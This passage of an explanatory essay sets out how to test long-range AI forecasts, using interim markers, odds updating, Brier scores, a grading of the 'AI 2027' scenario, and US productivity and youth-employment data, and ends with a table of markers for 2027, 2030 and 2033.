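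McKinsey's trillions and Pew's net job losses could not be measured. Nobody knows how far off those forecasts were, so a forecaster can't use them to decide whether to expect more or less change next time. The Forum's forecast of an "AI machine on a corporate board" would have been easy to fix by requiring that the AI system have a legally binding vote.

A forecast about 2036 can contain several of these errors at once. Suppose someone predicts that AI will do 30% of legal work by then, and the true figure is 5%. AI might be unable to do the work, law firms might not use it, or the forecaster and the statisticians might define legal work differently. Predicting capability and adoption separately would at least show which of those predictions was wrong.

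### A handful of famous forecasts

These cases are a poor guide to how often ten-year forecasts fail, because they became famous for what they predicted. Frey and Osborne's study had more than 4,100 citations by August 2019, largely because its 47% figure was so alarming. A forecast that most jobs would change slowly would have attracted less attention and might well have been more accurate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 forecasts are dramatic and only two of those come true, while 64 of the other 80 come true. In total, 66 of the 100 forecasts are correct. But someone who looked only at the dramatic ones, because newspapers had reported them, would conclude that forecasters are wrong 90% of the time.

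Forecasts can also become famous because they were accurate. Hundreds of people have written stories about the future of AI, and Kokotajlo's is well known partly because so much of it came true. Even if all of them had been guessing, the most accurate of several hundred stories would look impressive.

The forecasts aren't independent either. *Deep Shift* cites Frey and Osborne, and most of the forecasters lived through the same excitement about robots and self-driving cars. We may therefore learn more from their shared mistakes about the mood of 2013–2015 than about ten-year forecasts in general.

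A fairer test would choose the forecasts before looking at the results, for example by taking every dated prediction published in a set of journals in 2016. Even that might produce few usable forecasts. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for old long-range forecasts and found that most were too vague to score and hardly any included probabilities.

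## Testing a forecast before its date

A forecaster who expects large change by 2036 can start checking the forecast in 2027 by using interim markers, which are observable results due before the final date. A marker is useful if people who expect gradual change and people who expect fast change give it very different probabilities. "Companies will release better AI models in 2027" is useless as a marker because everyone expects it.

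A forecaster needs markers for capability, finished work, use, output and employment, because people who agree about one may disagree about another. For example, a longer time horizon is evidence against the view that AI itself will stall, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A productivity boom would be evidence against their view, but it might not show up in the statistics for years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half the variation in experts' AI forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. If two experts both give an event a 50% chance, its outcome gives no reason to trust one more than the other.

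### How far one result should move a forecaster

Take two views with invented probabilities. The gradual view gives a 90% chance that US labour productivity will grow by less than 2.5% a year, on average, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. The fast view gives this a 40% chance. A forecaster who finds the two views equally likely can imagine 100 possible futures and divide them up as follows:

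| Result | Gradual view is right | Fast view is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth under 2.5% | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Growth of 2.5% or more | 5 | 30 | 35 |

If growth is under 2.5%, only the 65 futures in the top row remain possible. The gradual view is right in 45 of them, so its probability rises from 50% to 69%. If growth is higher, the gradual view's probability falls to 5/35, or 14%. High growth would change the probability more because it had only a 10% chance under the gradual view, while low growth had a 40% chance under the fast view.

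The same calculation works from any starting point if the forecaster uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on the gradual view / chance of the result on the fast view).

Growth under 2.5% multiplies the odds on the gradual view by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Higher growth multiplies them by 0.1/0.6, or one-sixth.

This marker barely separates the gradual view from a sceptical one that expects almost nothing from AI. If the sceptic gives growth under 2.5% a 95% chance, then growth below that level moves a forecaster who was evenly divided between the two from 50% to 49% on the gradual view. Testing the sceptical view requires a different marker, such as the number of firms that can show higher profits from AI.

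### The Brier score

After several markers have come due, the forecaster can score all the probabilities together. The Brier score for one question is

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. One question was about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.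 If AI had failed, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event has a 70% chance should expect to score 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

One bad score is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters who give many events a 2.3% chance should see about one in 43 of them happen. Judging the superforecasters would take dozens of such questions. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

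Ten questions about AI can also amount to far fewer than ten tests, because one impressive new model may decide several of them at once. If the scores on *n* questions all have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is about as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. Suppose all ten results favour the gradual view by 2.25 to 1. A forecaster who treated them as independent would multiply the ratios and reach odds of about 3,300 to 1. With only 1.8 tests' worth of evidence, the odds would be roughly 4 to 1.

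### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. It contains enough numbers that its creators have been able to grade it twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario, and estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

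| Measure | "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median is 84%. To keep computing power from dominating the result, the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category, which gives 58–66%.

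The grade for time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast graders use. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario's dates. But the chart published with the forecast contained an error and showed a steeper line, and the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that line. The lower figure is the fairer grade for the forecast readers saw.

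In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace of AI progress at 70–90% of the scenario's, and Daniel Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. This second grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing SWE-bench result, so it doesn't show that AI sped up. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

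The scenario also has the leading AI company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026, and a central version of its timelines model puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks by then. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $65 billion. The valuation and the time horizon look out of reach. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of one working week is apparently a 50% horizon, so its 80% horizon must be much shorter.

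These grades are useful evidence about the speed of AI progress up to 2026, but they hardly test the distinctive claim of "AI 2027", which is that AI will then speed up its own development enormously. The scenario's early chapters mostly continue existing trends, and ordinary exponential progress could run at 65–75% of the scenario's pace for two years without that acceleration ever happening. The AI Futures Project itself expected that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to say with much confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

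### Panels that moved and dates that slipped

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best published 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

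In 18 days, the best figure had covered more than 80% of the rise the experts expected in eight months. The panel had underestimated a model that Anthropic had been using internally since February, so AI hadn't made eight months of progress in those 18 days. By the end of the year, the best 80% horizon had probably passed all three medians. Astra's 80% horizon would be about four hours if it is a tenth of its 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. Even so, beating a median is only mildly surprising, because the forecaster gave it a 50% chance.

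Forecasters have also overestimated benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 81%. The respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who reviewed her own answers found that she had made both mistakes, and noted that people usually expect AI to do well on tests and poorly in the market.

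Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on sites such as Metaculus, which combines volunteers' predictions, fell from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or roughly 2030. By July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version. The date for the stronger system moved later during a year in which AI reached gold-medal standard in mathematics and time horizons grew quickly. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

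The Metaculus date for general AI can move later even when AI has progressed as fast as forecasters expected. If a forecaster always gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, her median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later every year, even without any news. The Metaculus question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and an AI winning a mathematics medal does little to bring that closer.

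Forecast dates depend even more on how the AI is defined than on the news. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. That is 18 years after the Metaculus date. It also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which such AI is more likely than not would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065. None of these dates has arrived, so we can't yet tell which forecasters are right.

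### American productivity so far

Annual figures for US labour productivity show no acceleration as AI spread. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. In the newest official figures, reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but was up 2.1% from a year earlier.

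Productivity growth figures for single quarters are too unreliable to use as markers. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, and Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* (2026) gives the later figure of 1.8%. For the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%. Either revision would have reversed the result of a bet on whether growth that quarter would exceed 2%.

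A longer average is more informative. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is therefore nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. AI can explain little of this gain, because much of the period came before ChatGPT. The rough estimate from Acemoglu's formula was that AI would add 0.3% to TFP by mid-2026. Even if extra investment added another 0.15% to output per hour, AI would account for less than a tenth of the gain.

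The faster pace since 2019 makes the 2.5% marker weaker than it first looked. A forecaster with a gradual view who took 1.5% as normal growth could reasonably give a 90% chance to growth under 2.5%. One who took 2.2% as normal might give only 70%, since growth could pass 2.5% for reasons unrelated to AI. With the 70% forecast, growth of 2.5% or more would lower the gradual view's probability from 50% to 33%, compared with 14% under the 90% forecast.

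Labour's share of output in these businesses fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Korinek and colleagues' faster scenarios predict a falling share. But the share began falling long before modern AI, so the forecaster should look for a faster decline rather than a new low.

### Jobs and the gap for young workers

Total employment shows no sign of mass displacement. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but the unemployment rate dipped to 4.0%. The economy had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, up from 9,700 a month in 2025.

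These numbers are hard to use as a test of AI's effect on jobs. With less immigration and more people retiring, some economists think the country needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, so slow job growth no longer means a weak labour market. Building the equipment for AI also creates jobs. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier, and construction and manufacturing were both hiring again. This hiring could hide office job losses for a few years.

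The best-known evidence of such losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which compares occupations by their exposure to AI, using payroll records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. In the paper's August 2026 revision, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mainly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks.

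The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) wrongly describes a 19% gap between two groups as a 19% fall in its headline, but the article has the right figures. Young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, the first group ended up 19% behind the second, and nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

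Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap persists when they exclude technology firms or control for remote work and rising interest rates. *Graduating in the age of AI* (Klement, 2026) describes an analysis in which Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a similar decline among people aged 22 to 24, although some of the trends started in the pandemic.

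Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey to check whether AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates. They examined June, July and August 2026, when any effect should have been easiest to see. Unemployment hadn't spiked compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either. They did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and occupations that allow remote work, which suggests another possible cause.

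Both results could be true, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes a builder or a teacher adds to the gap in exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. A forecaster who expects AI to close off certain careers should therefore watch the gap, and one who expects it to leave people without work should watch unemployment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) says it doesn't know whether the gap will grow, hold steady or reverse.

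### How a test goes wrong

Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so high that further progress no longer shows. So a marker for 2033 that names one of today's benchmarks will almost certainly be useless by then. It would be safer to name an organisation and a type of measurement, such as the longest 80% time horizon that METR reports, and to include a second measure in case METR stops publishing it.

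The measure can also change before the forecast's date, as the Census Bureau's question about AI did in 2025. The figures for young workers changed too. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a gap of 13% in its first version, according to The Indian Express, 16% in the version of November 2025, and 19% in the latest. Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) gives 15% for July 2025 on the newer basis, so the gap grew by four points in a year, although comparing the first version with the latest suggests six. Whoever writes the marker should say which version counts, and should ask for both old and new figures for at least one date if the method changes.

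Forecasters are tempted to loosen their criteria after seeing the result. The AI Futures Project's biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, which it measured with a survey question. When the survey showed no change, the group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, because AI did seem much more prominent. The group may well be right, but the prediction still failed on the measure it had chosen. It is better to consider whether a measure is suitable before the result is known. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay as on track on three major predictions, clearly wrong on one, and open or too early to judge on four. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can later check whether the grader followed those rules.

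A forecast is hardest to test when people act on it. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers would misread the new year, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the warnings were exaggerated or the repairs worked. The same could happen to a forecast that AI will shut young people out of office work, if it leads a government to subsidise their first jobs. Forecasts of rapid progress can also help make themselves true by attracting investment that speeds up the work.

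One solution is to make the forecast conditional. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It was unclear whether its earlier dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The condition makes the forecast more precise, but it gives the forecaster an excuse if the forecast fails, because companies will always have paused something and governments will always have passed some law. After OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for example, the group could say that the condition hadn't been met. To prevent this, the forecaster can name the events that would cancel the forecast, such as a legal limit on training compute or a pause of at least six months by the three largest developers. The forecaster can then give a second probability that applies if one of these events happens.

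### Markers for 2027, 2030 and 2033

The table gives nine markers, with values for the end of 2027, 2030 and 2033 in that order. The two thresholds marked with asterisks are based on Sarma and colleagues, who would rethink forecasts of slow progress if AI could complete several-week software projects on its own or had substantially automated more than half of AI research. All the other figures for the two paths are illustrative. The row on firms' use of AI extends the adoption curves refitted to the latest Census data, with a ceiling of 50% for the gradual path and 100% for the fast one.

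| Marker | Latest value | Gradual path | Fast path | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3.1 hours (May 2026) | 8 hours; 1 working week; 1 working month | Over 2 working weeks*; then beyond the test's range | METR |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | 35%; 45%; under 50%* | Over 50%*; 85%; 95% | Anthropic |
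| Total early use of new apps, compared with mid-2025 | No rise | 1.1 times; 1.3 times; 1.5 times | 1.5 times; 3 times; 6 times | A repeat of Demirer and colleagues' study |
| Firms that use AI | 24.6% (October 2026) | 34%; 47%; 50% | 37%; 72%; 92% | Census Bureau |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | Under 40% (2026) | 40%; 50%; 60% | 50%; 75%; 90% | McKinsey |
| Average annual growth in labour productivity from the end of 2026 | 2.2% since late 2019 | 2.1%; 2.1%; 2.2% | 2.5%; 3%; 4% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
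| Labour's share of business output | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) | 53%; 52%; 52% | 52%; 49%; 45% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Employment gap for workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | 19% (June 2026) | 20%; 22%; 22% | 25%; 40%; 50% | Stanford's monthly dashboard |
| People aged 25–54 with a job | About 80% | 80%; 80%; 80% | 79%; 76%; 72% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Only the first two rows are likely to provide much evidence by the end of 2027. The two adoption curves will be three points apart, and a single year's productivity growth could differ from either path by more than the paths differ from each other. The productivity row should start to be useful in 2030, but by then METR's current tasks will probably be too easy to measure the best models.

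Several of the sources have weaknesses. The second row relies on Anthropic's own ratings, so an outside audit would make it much stronger. The dashboard for young workers is one of three that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched as its AI Economic Indicators, and it could end if ADP stopped sharing its data. The forecaster should choose replacement sources now.

The path columns give one typical value for each view, which isn't enough to update the forecast or compute a Brier score. To do either, the forecaster has to turn each row into a yes-or-no question and give the probability of a yes under each view. For example, "At least 60% of firms use AI at the end of 2030" might get 10% under the gradual view and 75% under the fast one. If the answer was yes, a forecaster who had given the fast view a 50% probability would raise it to 88%.

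The results may well be mixed. If the first two rows follow the fast path and the other seven follow the gradual one, AI will have improved quickly while the economy changed slowly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If productivity follows the fast path while few firms report any benefit from AI, the forecaster should look for a cause other than AI.
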